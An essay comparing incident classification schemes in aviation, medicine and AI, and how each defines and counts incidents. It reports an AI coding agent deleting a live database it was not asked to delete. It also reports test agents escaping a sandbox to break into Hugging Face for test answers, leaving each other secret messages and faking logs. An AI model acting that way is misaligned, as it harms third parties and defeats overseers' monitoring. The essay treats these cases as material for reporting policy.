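# Lessons for AI incident reporting from classification schemes in medicine and aviation

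## What an incident classification scheme is, and which ones are compared

An incident classification scheme is a set of rules for turning accounts of things that went wrong into records that people can search, count and compare. Aviation and medicine have used such schemes for decades. A pilot who misheard a clearance, or a nurse who caught a mismatched bag of blood in time, writes down what happened. Someone else sorts the account into categories, and it goes into a database. Since about 2020, several groups have built similar databases for failures of AI systems. They face many of the same choices that the designers of the older schemes made, with mixed results.

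The main reason to collect incident reports is that a danger often hurts people other than those who first encountered it. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same spot six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, and this gap led to the creation of the American aviation scheme.

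In *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) lists learning as one purpose of incident reporting, along with public accountability, responding to the patients and families involved, sending out alerts and gauging the level of risk. Some of these purposes conflict, since staff who expect blame report less. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical American industries and concluded that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability.

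A large collection of incident reports needs categories. NASA's scheme received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and WHO mentions one large hospital in the English Midlands with 30,000 a year. An analyst can read each report as it arrives, but nobody can reread them all to find out how often crews misread an altitude. Word searches are unreliable because people describe the same event in different words. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* collects five news reports on one event in July 2025, when an AI coding tool from Replit deleted a customer's live database. In one headline the tool deletes a database, in another it wipes one, and in a third it deletes a codebase, which is a different thing. Most schemes therefore keep the free-text account, called the narrative, and attach codes to it. In NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the codes are for retrieval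 and analysis, while researchers and trainers read the narratives for detail.

### From event to action

An incident on 24 April 2026 shows the steps from mishap to remedy. PocketOS sells booking and payment software to car rental firms. An AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to a technical account from Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command for a live storage volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's programming interface carried out delete commands immediately, so the production database disappeared, and the backups appeared to be gone too.

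Someone then has to notice the event. The one at PocketOS was obvious to its founder, Jer Crane, because customers' reservations were missing. Other events are easier to overlook. Flight data automatically show that an aircraft has broken its altitude limit, though not always why. Hospitals depend far more on staff to notice events, and WHO cites studies in which reporting systems detected only 7–15% of adverse events. The definition of an incident determines which of the events people notice they should report. If Crane had stopped the command in time, the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" excludes them, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes.

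A pilot would next have filled in a report form, but Crane posted on X. The form matters, and so does the reporting channel, meaning who receives the report, who learns the reporter's name, and what legal protection the reporter gets. News outlets covered Crane's post, and the AI Incident Database groups three of their articles under one number as *Incident 1469*. The articles are reports, and the numbered entry is a record. NASA's analysts also merge reports when several people report one event, so every scheme also needs a rule for what counts as *one* incident.

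Then a coder, who may be a person or a program, assigns categories. At NASA, two analysts screen each report within five working days and pick out those that need fuller analysis. An analyst codes these using NASA's list of categories, sometimes telephones the reporter to clarify a point, and sends the result for a final check. A program coded record 1469. It assigned the category "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and the subcategory "lack of capability or robustness". It also coded the cause as AI, the timing as after deployment and the intent as unintentional. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has a different set of codes for the same event. It lists the harm as economic and reputational, and the industries as IT hosting and real estate, though real estate is an odd label for a firm that serves car rental companies.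 This step also includes severity grades, cause codes, inter-coder agreement (the extent to which coders working separately give the same report the same codes), and the newer question of how well language models code reports.

Codes should be useful when records are pooled. The Replit record of 2025 has the same five codes as the PocketOS record, so a search by code that finds one also finds the other. The database also lists "similar incidents" by comparing texts, but its list for PocketOS omits Replit and includes a game with badly balanced AI, a security robot that fell into a fountain and the theft of money from a cryptocurrency fund. This is only modest evidence for coding, because "lack of capability or robustness" is a wide category and a reader would still have to pick Replit out of everything else in it. Revising the categories can also make pooled records harder to compare. A changed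 definition can produce a break in series, a point after which counts are no longer comparable with earlier ones.

Finally, someone may or may not act on the incident. Railway recovered the data, and Crane shared the news on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, Railway announced that deletions through its programming interface would stay reversible for 48 hours, as they already did on its dashboard. Railway was involved in the event, so it did not need an incident database to learn of it. It is harder for a reporting scheme to get someone who was not involved to act. NASA has no power to fix problems itself, so it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to those who do. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport committed to enlarging a painted "X" on its pavement and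 moving it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway in use.

### Fields, categories and what they classify

A schema is different from a taxonomy, though people often use the words interchangeably. A schema is the set of fields in a report or record, with the type of answer each field allows. A taxonomy is the set of categories, usually in levels, from which a field's answer is chosen. In record 1469, the incident date and the harmed parties are fields of the schema. The seven risk domains and their 24 subdomains are a taxonomy, and they supply the answers to two other fields. Either can change without the other. England's older national scheme for patient safety mostly allowed one incident type per report, while its replacement has more fields that accept several answers, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*.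 This change to the schema would alter the counts even if every category kept its name.

A taxonomy can sort an event by its harm, its type or its cause. In an example from WHO, someone connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. Sorted by harm, this is a near miss if staff catch it before the transfusion starts, a "no harm incident" if the patient receives the blood but it is compatible, and a harmful incident if the patient reacts and dies. The event type is wrong blood in all three cases. The cause could be two similar labels or an interrupted check, and a reader couldn't tell which from the harm or type codes.

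In the PocketOS incident, the harm was lost business and a damaged reputation, the event type was an unauthorised deletion, and the causes included a token with far more access than the task required and an interface with no undo. Neither of the two AI databases codes those causes in its record, although they are what Railway set out to change. The free-text description in record 1469 does mention the token. In a comparison that fits this case, reprinted by WHO, the safety researcher Carl Macrae says that other industries use simple taxonomies for basic analysis and for finding old reports, whereas health care tends to expect its taxonomies to explain complex events.

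### The schemes

Some of the schemes compared here are databases that people submit reports to. Others are only sets of categories or standard forms that other organisations use for their own reports, so they have no report count.

Three of the schemes come from aviation. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 15 April 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. It collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew to find weaknesses in the airspace system, and has received over 2.3 million. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has run the Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP) since 1976 so that states can send it accident and incident data in a common code. A joint team from ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), an American-led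 group of regulators and companies, maintains a much shorter companion list of about three dozen occurrence categories, such as bird strikes and runway excursions. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) in 2000 after work on American military accidents. It covers only human causes, which it sorts into four levels, from the unsafe act up to the influence of the organisation.

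The largest of the medical schemes is England's National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), which gathered patient safety incidents from October 2003, mostly from hospitals, and holds about 30 million records. Its successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), began in July 2021 and receives about 3 million records a year. NHS England dates the final shutdown of the NRLS to June 2024, though in its own comparison table the system stops operating in June 2021. WHO's International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS), whose present form dates from 2009, is a framework of shared concepts and definitions that an expert group drew up so that countries could compare their data. The Common Formats, first released in 2008, are standard definitions and report forms from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Hospitals use them to send reports to outside patient safety organisations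 in a form that can be combined.

The AI schemes are younger and depend on one another more. The AI Incident Database (AIID), public since 2020 and run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, aims to make repeat incidents less likely. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by AIID editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), names cybersecurity's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as a model. The AIID's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) in 2023 to show patterns of risk over time. AIM uses a program to collect and classify news stories. In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AIID's total. The AI, Algorithmic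 and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), an independent project begun in 2019, takes submissions from the public and covers events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, introduced by Mylius (2025) in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, uses a language model to sort the AIID's reports by risk and severity. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, it now covers about 1,600 incidents. These all come from the AIID, so a trend that appears in both the AIID and the tracker is only one piece of evidence.

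### Two limits on the comparison

AI systems change much faster than aircraft or hospitals. In recent years, NASA's staff ran a search for the FAA on slat and speed-limit faults in the Boeing 737, a family of aircraft that airlines have flown since the 1960s. A category for such faults can stay useful for decades. Sidhu and colleagues argue that an AI taxonomy built around technical methods before the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, would now put most incidents in "other", without distinguishing among them. Frequent revision avoids this but makes counts harder to compare over time. The AI models that classify the reports also change quickly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes tests of possible replacements for the tracker's current model and a plan to reclassify all the reports with an updated one.

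The other difference is who does the reporting. Pilots and nurses report events they were involved in, while most AI incident records come from outsiders working from news stories. Wei and Heim observe that AI incident databases often lack the information needed for safety learning. In the PocketOS case, the useful details became public only because Crane and Railway chose to publish them. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Relying on early news can also leave a record out of date. The OECD's summary includes "significant data loss" but omits the recovery.

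News coverage also distorts counts. Atherton warns that a cluster of Kosovo incidents in mid-2026 partly reflects a decision to search the Kosovo press. The older schemes' counts are incomplete too, because hospital staff leave so much unreported, and NASA does not verify the reports it receives. The older schemes still have a limited advantage, because NASA's analysts can telephone the person who was there. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require some AI companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, which should produce more first-hand accounts, though not necessarily public ones.

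## How the category sets were built and first tested

The makers of the older schemes wrote their categories in very different ways. WHO asked a group of experts to agree on a common set. Shappell and Wiegmann started with a theory of accidents and revised it using crash files. CAST and ICAO formed a joint team to maintain a short list of categories, with notes on how to apply each one.

Three criteria help in judging the results. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, took them from earlier work by Fleishman and colleagues and applied them to a military version of HFACS. Internal validity is the extent to which a taxonomy has a logical order and no more categories than it needs, so that novices can use it reliably after little training. External validity is the extent to which it achieves its designers' objectives. The third criterion is usefulness, which includes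 efficiency. A taxonomy can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, coders would agree perfectly on a taxonomy with only one category, but nobody would learn anything from it.

### Expert consensus: the ICPS

WHO's project began in 2005. Several countries already had schemes for classifying patient safety incidents, but their schemes used different terms and definitions, which made their data hard to combine (Sherman, Castro and colleagues, *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, 2009). In a companion paper with the same main title, Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009) cite a survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event".

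The drafting group included specialists in patient safety, classification theory, health informatics, law and medicine, along with patient advocates. It first agreed on eight principles, including that the classification must rest on concepts rather than labels, suit health care in rich and poor countries, and build on existing schemes. The group drew mainly on four such schemes: England's NRLS, an American hospital accreditor's taxonomy, an Australian scheme and a Dutch one. Sherman and colleagues disclose that some members had ties to these schemes. The group was therefore partly judging its own work, which is hard to avoid because the people who know most about classifying incidents have usually built a scheme themselves.

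The group then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire, the organisers revise the draft, and the experts answer again. Thomson, Lewalle and colleagues (2009) report in another companion paper that 253 people responded to the first round. Of these, 14% thought the draft lacked at least one class, but most of them meant smaller concepts that belonged inside the existing classes. Respondents also wanted a clearer account of the scheme's purpose, structure and depth. Responses in the second round were more positive, but only 30% of the first-round respondents, about 76 people, took part. They may have been the people who already liked the project, so their responses are weak evidence that the draft had improved. The group still made significant changes after the second round.

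At later meetings, specialists in safety, systems engineering, health policy, medicine and law examined the framework, and native speakers of French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean considered whether its terms worked in their languages. According to WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009), these experts found it "fit for purpose".

The result has ten classes and about 600 concepts. Two classes, incident type and patient outcome, sort the events. Four more describe the patient, the circumstances, the contributing factors and the consequences for the organisation. The other four cover how someone detected the incident, what limited it, what staff did to make up for the harm, and what they changed to prevent a repeat. There are 13 main incident types, such as medication, documentation and medical equipment, and one incident can have several.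 In an example from Runciman and colleagues, a wrongly set infusion pump delivers an overdose of sedative, which counts under both medication and equipment. In 2009 only 48 key concepts had agreed definitions, including very general ones such as "patient" and "health".

WHO's 2009 report describes the ICPS as "not yet a complete classification", and on the report's web page WHO states that the framework "is not a classification" at all. One of WHO's examples shows the practical consequences. A patient taking the blood thinner warfarin gets up at night and falls. If the patient is unharmed, the incident type is a fall. If staff find the patient unconscious in the morning, the type is likely to be clinical management, and the fall becomes a contributing factor. WHO leaves the choice of a main incident type to each system's "context specific business rules", so two hospitals could both follow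 the ICPS and still produce counts of falls that can't be compared.

Sherman and colleagues had called for more testing in real settings. McElroy, Woods and colleagues (2016), in *Applying the WHO conceptual framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety*, reported the first such test in surgery that they knew of. Within a day of each liver or kidney transplant at one large American hospital, they emailed a questionnaire to everyone who had worked on the operation. Coders found 227 incidents in the 320 replies used, and tried to classify each by severity and type and to identify its contributing factors.

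The team soon needed rules that the ICPS lacked. A delay could be an incident, the cause of another incident, or the outcome of one. The team decided to code delays as incidents, partly because surgical staff tend to tolerate them and so nobody notices how much they add up to. "Handover" and "transfer of care" overlapped, so the team used "handover" for a change of staff and "transfer of care" for physically moving the patient. Coders also tended to infer contributing factors from their own clinical experience, so the team eventually told them to code only factors explicitly mentioned in the reply.

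Some events had no suitable category. Staff complained in 23 replies about pagers and phones going off during operations, but the ICPS had no code for distraction. The team put these complaints under the category for matching workload to staff, with an extra code for electronic communication. The ICPS also had no code for graft materials such as blood vessels, so the team put these under "blood/blood products". Six coders then tested a revised codebook and agreed 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 76% after one further revision.

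In Australia, Mitchell and Faris (2018) also had to do considerable work before they could use the ICPS to classify deaths after medical or surgical complications. In *Operationalising the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety*, they reported that many items had no definition, some categories overlapped, and some events fitted no category. They wrote the missing definitions, reordered the subcategories, and let coders record up to four incident types per death. Researchers then applied the modified version to 500 coroners' findings (*Using the WHO International Classification of Patient Safety Framework*, 2019).

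The Delphi respondents commented on a draft but were not asked to code reports with it. Their approval is evidence that people from different professions and countries could accept the terms, which mattered when "error" had 17 definitions. It is weak evidence that coders could find a category for a ringing pager, or that two coders would choose the same one. Coding 320 replies exposed gaps that remained after a survey of 253 experts. McElroy and colleagues studied one kind of surgery at one hospital and used only part of the framework, so a wider trial would probably have found more gaps.

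Experts can also test a scheme while they are building it. A group in Groningen, in the Netherlands, started from the ICPS, a local report form and 284 examples of substandard care around childbirth. *Classification of substandard factors in perinatal care* describes nine sessions. At each one, the group coded a random sample of the examples with the latest draft and then discussed its disagreements. One recurring difficulty was that a medication problem could just as easily go under medical practice in general. The group resolved this with a strict hierarchy before anyone else used the scheme.

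### A theory revised against accident files: HFACS

HFACS began with the psychologist James Reason's model of an accident as the last step in a chain. Active failures, such as a pilot misreading an instrument, come just before the accident. Latent failures come earlier and can go unnoticed for days or much longer. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) gives the example of a supervisor who sends two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night. If they crash, the crew made the final mistakes, but the supervisor had already put them at risk. One level further back, the organisation may have cut the training budget.

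People often call this the "Swiss cheese" model, because each layer of defence has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Shappell and Wiegmann objected that the theory never specified what the holes were, so investigators couldn't look for them. They developed a set of categories from more than 300 naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from the US Army and Air Force, the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American civil accidents.

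The table lists the 19 HFACS categories as they stood when the American military adapted them. The last column shows how many detailed codes the military version added at each level, with counts taken from O'Connor's breakdown.

| Level | HFACS categories | Added codes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; decision errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations | 16 |
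| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management; personal readiness | 92 |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations | 19 |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process | 20 |

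A theory helps draw boundaries between categories. Errors happen within the rules, while violations deliberately break them. A perceptual error is a pilot's mistaken response to an illusion, not the illusion itself. For example, an aircraft can seem higher than it is when flying over featureless ground at night. Many pilots experience this illusion but trust their instruments and land safely, so only those who respond by descending too far have made a perceptual error.

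A theory also directs attention to places where investigators had not been looking. Shappell and Wiegmann note that most investigations concentrate on the crew and therefore find most causes there. This also limits the method, because accident files can only support categories for things that investigators wrote down. The files were probably much less useful for building categories about supervision and organisations than about pilots.

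Other researchers criticised HFACS as too coarse to identify specific operational problems. A task force at the US Department of Defense responded by adding the 147 detailed codes, called nanocodes. For example, an investigator can now classify a skill-based error as a checklist error, a breakdown in visual scan or one of four other types. The task force also dropped the distinction between routine and exceptional violations and replaced the single category for adverse mental states with separate ones for cognitive, psycho-behavioural and perceptual factors. In 2005 all the services agreed to use the new version for accidents in the air, on the ground and at sea.

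Three years later, O'Connor published a study, presenting it as the first attempt to evaluate this version. After two hours of practice with the scheme, 123 naval aviators training as safety officers coded one of two real accidents. O'Connor measured internal validity by how much the trainees agreed with each other, and external validity by how much they agreed with codes two experts had chosen together. The experts chose 47 codes across the two accidents, and the trainees matched them significantly more often than chance on only 15. O'Connor concluded that the scheme needed fewer codes, less overlap and more training.

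More practice might have improved these results, but O'Connor had picked accidents that were easy to understand, so coders could do worse in field investigations. Agreement with two experts measures accuracy only if the experts are right. O'Connor treated reliability and accuracy as preconditions for usefulness, and did not observe whether anyone had used the codes to spot a trend or prevent an accident. Even so, briefly trained coders could not consistently apply much of the detail that the task force had added to make HFACS more useful.

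### A short list with notes: the CAST/ICAO categories

CAST and ICAO set up their Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT) in 1999. According to the reference article *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, the lack of standard terms was hindering the analysis and sharing of safety data, and existing taxonomies often had no categories for the hazards of new technology.

Each of the team's categories has a name, a short identifier, a definition and usage notes that clarify what the definition leaves unclear. In the version used by ECCAIRS, the European system for reporting aviation occurrences, the aerodrome category covers problems with an airport's design, services or functions. According to its notes, this includes runways, lighting, markings and signs, and an occurrence need not involve an aircraft. A coder would therefore know to use this category for a report about the painted "X" at Los Angeles,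 even if no pilot had yet mistaken the area for a taxiway.

Coders may assign several categories to one occurrence, which the introduction reproduced in IO-Aero's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* describes as important to the design. If an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, coders can record both without deciding which was the main problem. Shappell and Wiegmann also considered that decision unreliable. The drawback of allowing several categories is that their totals add up to more than the number of occurrences, so an analyst can't treat them as shares of a whole.

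The rule has exceptions. Under one usage note, if a drone strays from its intended path because a component failure cut its data link, coders should use the component failure category "only", according to CICTT's revision log. WHO's example of the patient who fell raises the same problem, since one event leads to another and either could count as the incident. WHO left the choice to each local system, but CICTT put its choice in the shared list, which makes it far more likely that two countries will count such cases in the same way.

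A short list also needs a rule for which categories to include. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), whose own list has a structure similar to ICAO's, includes a category only if such events are commonly reported or are rare but important. ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* gives as its guiding principle that relatively simple coding "greatly increases the quality of the data". This is not a measured result, but the trouble that O'Connor's trainees had with 147 codes is consistent with it. Usage notes can't replace a trial, because they settle only the cases that the team has thought of. The team can find the others only by comparing coders' work.

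### How the AI taxonomies compare

MIT built its two taxonomies from existing literature on AI risk. Sidhu and colleagues trace the causal one, which supplies the codes for entity, intent and timing in the PocketOS record, to a 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The other, a set of seven risk domains, extends a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. WHO's group also built on earlier work, but its sources included schemes already in use for sorting incidents, whereas MIT's described what might go wrong. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of real events as an open problem.

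The PocketOS incident is an example. It fits awkwardly under "Lack of capability or robustness", though that heading is sensible in a list of risks. The trouble was more that the agent deleted a database nobody had asked it to delete than that it lacked capability. MIT's categories have been applied to many incidents through the MIT tracker, but only since the taxonomies' release and for a purpose their makers had not originally designed them for.

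The 2023 AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, divides harm into tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, and intangible harm, which covers everything else. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and sorts harm into categories such as physical health, financial loss and human rights violations. Requiring tangible harm to be observable should help coders, because they can check a news story for an injury or a financial loss more easily than they can judge whether a model lacked robustness. AIAAIC's harm taxonomy draws on AIAAIC's own incident repository and on earlier taxonomies, and its developers refined the draft categories through trial annotation.

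The AIID hosts the CSET and MIT taxonomies side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues see an advantage in this, because people can use a taxonomy of harms and a taxonomy of causes to answer different questions. They also report that the AIID has not applied any of its taxonomies to the whole database. This limits what the editors can learn about the categories, because people only discover awkward cases, like those that led McElroy and colleagues to add rules, when they try to code them.

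Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, argues that some problems come from classification itself, so revising a scheme to add categories will only move them elsewhere. Jabin gives the example of a hospital ordering system that lets a doctor enter the same prescription twice. Depending on the scheme, this is a medication error, a typing mistake, a workflow problem or a software design fault, and none of those codes captures how the screen and the doctor's working conditions combined to produce it. Jabin supports this argument without measurements, and the gains from McElroy and colleagues' codebook suggest that revision is still worthwhile. But the objection applies well to PocketOS, where the agent's action, the token's excessive permissions and the lack of an undo were disastrous only in combination. Allowing several codes per incident, as CICTT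 does, would record all three, though readers would still need the narrative to see how each one made the others worse.

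## What counts as an incident, and as one incident

Before classifying an event, people have to decide whether it belongs in the database, which depends on the scheme's threshold for inclusion, and how many records it should have, which depends on the unit of counting. Both rules affect every total the database produces. For example, the FAA's count of runway incursions jumped when the agency adopted a wider definition.

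### Harm, near misses and closed lists

Some schemes accept only events that caused harm. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, defines a sentinel event as one that reaches a patient and results in death, severe harm or permanent harm. An injury is easier to verify than a danger, and a high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. But the threshold also excludes warnings. Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Dulles, another crew narrowly missed the same mountain. Nobody was harmed, so a scheme like this would not have accepted their report.

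Other schemes also accept near misses. This provides more to learn from but also creates more borderline cases, because almost any mistake could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances. The AIID accepts "near harm", which Paeth and colleagues explain as behaviour that would have caused harm if not for something in the surroundings. Their example is a record of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

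A scheme can also accept more reports than it requires. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of American aviation, where people must always report accidents, meaning events with deaths, injuries or enough damage. Reporting a less serious "incident" is voluntary unless an authority demands it.

A closed list names the reportable events in advance. The National Quality Forum (NQF), a nonprofit that works on healthcare standards, has kept a list of "serious reportable events" since 2002, and more than 30 states use all or part of it. The Joint Commission has had its own list of sentinel events since 1996, so many hospitals have had to work with two sets of rules. The Joint Commission and NQF's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) commits the Joint Commission to adopting all 28 events on NQF's updated list by 1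 January 2027. The Joint Commission will also keep three of its own, which cover homicide, sexual assault and physical assault of staff. Thirteen of the 28 match events already on its list. The other 15 will be new, though most already met its general definition of a sentinel event.

NQF settled the near-miss question separately for each event. Nineteen of the event names include "patient harm", so a fall counts only if it seriously hurts the patient. The other nine include "regardless of the outcome". Two of these are operating on the wrong patient and taking an unscreened object into the room with the MRI scanner. Hospitals should report such events even if nobody gets hurt, because NQF considers them signs of a weakness in the hospital's safeguards. This seems better than one rule for every event. A hospital learns fairly little from a fall that does no harm, but if an oxygen cylinder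 ends up next to the scanner's magnet, it learns that its screening failed.

Drawing up and using a list still takes judgement. NQF's experts considered more than 70 candidate events, and to qualify, an event has to be serious, largely preventable and clearly tied to a patient's encounter with the health system. States that adopted earlier versions often changed the definitions, which made national totals hard to compile, so the new list comes with more than 100 pages of guidance. Some thresholds have also changed. The Joint Commission's current entry for radiotherapy includes overdoses only if they are more than 25% above the planned dose, while the new entry covers any wrong dose. A hospital could therefore report more events in 2027 without any change in its care.

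Lists also go out of date. NQF did not revise its list between 2011 and the latest update, while care spread to video calls and patients' homes. The Joint Commission partly addresses this problem by encouraging hospitals to report any event that meets its general definition, even if it is not listed. A list of AI events would need a similar fallback and much more frequent revision.

### Events with no clear harm or cause

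WHO has measured how many safety events fit a scheme designed for events with a definite harm and a definite cause. Hospitals around the world record diagnoses using WHO's International Classification of Diseases, and the latest edition, ICD-11, can also code harm from health care. *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events* describes how this coding divides an event into a harm, a cause and a mode. The harm is what happened to the patient, such as an injury. The cause is the healthcare activity behind it, such as a drug, a procedure or a device. The mode is how the cause led to the harm, such as a perforation, a malfunction or mismatched blood. A coder links the three codes into one expression, on the presumption that the healthcare activity caused the harm.

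Forster, Bernard and colleagues (2017), in *A World Health Organization field trial assessing a proposed ICD-11 framework*, tested a draft of this model on 45 short case descriptions. Members of WHO's advisory group on quality and safety rated the cases independently. The researchers called a part of the model "classifiable" for a case if more than half of the raters could assign that part a code.

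| | Cases | Cause and mode also classifiable | Cause and mode not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm classifiable | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| No evident harm | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 45 | 25 | 20 |

Only 20 of the 45 cases (44%) fitted all three parts. The cases that fitted had an obvious link between cause and effect, as when a nurse gives the wrong drug. Pressure ulcers were among the cases that didn't fit, because they develop slowly and it is often unclear whether better care would have prevented them. Most of the events without harm had no usable codes, and Forster and colleagues mention extra categories as one possible solution.

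The test was also rather lenient. Raters only had to find a code, and a case could pass even if they all chose different ones. They were specialists, and at least some of the cases came from published collections, according to AHRQ PSNet's 2017 summary of the trial, so the descriptions were probably clearer than most hospital notes. Ordinary coders with ordinary records would probably do worse. However, the trial tested a draft, and later guidance deals with part of the problem. *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model* has coders first check whether there is an established causal link to health care, and use the model only if there is. That makes the coded data cleaner, but ambiguous events still need to be recorded somewhere else.

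An AI schema with compulsory fields for harm and cause would have the same problem, because coders would have to leave out events with no known harm or cause, or invent answers for them. It would be better to let them enter "none so far" for harm and "not known" for cause, and to keep these separate, since an event that hurt nobody is different from one whose effects nobody has checked. Goals, Methods, and Failures, a taxonomy of technical failures hosted by the AIID, partly does this by marking each answer as "known" or "potential".

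Many AI incidents resemble the pressure ulcer more than the wrong drug, because they have no clear starting point. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to influence decisions. The AIID also counts something as an incident only if the harm would not have happened without the AI system, which can be impossible to establish when officials were making decisions alongside it.

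### The AI definitions, applied to one escape

An event in the summer of 2026 shows how much the AI definitions differ. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models, inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe the financial harm as limited, and nobody was physically injured.

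Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, so this was more than a near miss. It would have been a near miss if OpenAI had noticed the escape and cut the connection before the agents reached anyone else's systems. The table applies each definition to both the actual breach and this hypothetical near miss. Apart from California's decision on the actual breach, the verdicts are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and a regulator or editor could disagree.

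| Definition | What it covers | Actual breach | Escape stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Yes | Probably, as near harm |
| OECD incident | Events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Probably | No |
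| OECD hazard | Potential harm that has not occurred | No, if it counts as an incident | Yes |
| AIAAIC incident | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Yes | Only if it became public |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful | No |
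| California SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Three kinds of event that cause actual harm, and one kind of deception by a model | No, according to a state official | Almost certainly not |

The definitions that accept near misses belong to voluntary databases, which rely mostly on public information. An escape that OpenAI had stopped in time might never have become public. The laws can compel companies to disclose incidents, but their thresholds are too high to include this near miss. So it would probably have gone unrecorded under every definition in the table, even though four of the six could in principle have covered at least one version of the event.

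California's definition is the most complicated. Three of its four categories require harm: death or injury from access to or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena give the threshold for the third as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

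Arnold and Llerena considered each element of the fourth category in July 2026. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skills and its design didn't include attacking a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to show, because the damage was so far from the harm the law was written to address.

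At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger, although they don't settle the question of catastrophic risk. They also support Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that companies and officials often can't tell whether an event meets these conditions until someone has done the investigation that a report is supposed to start.

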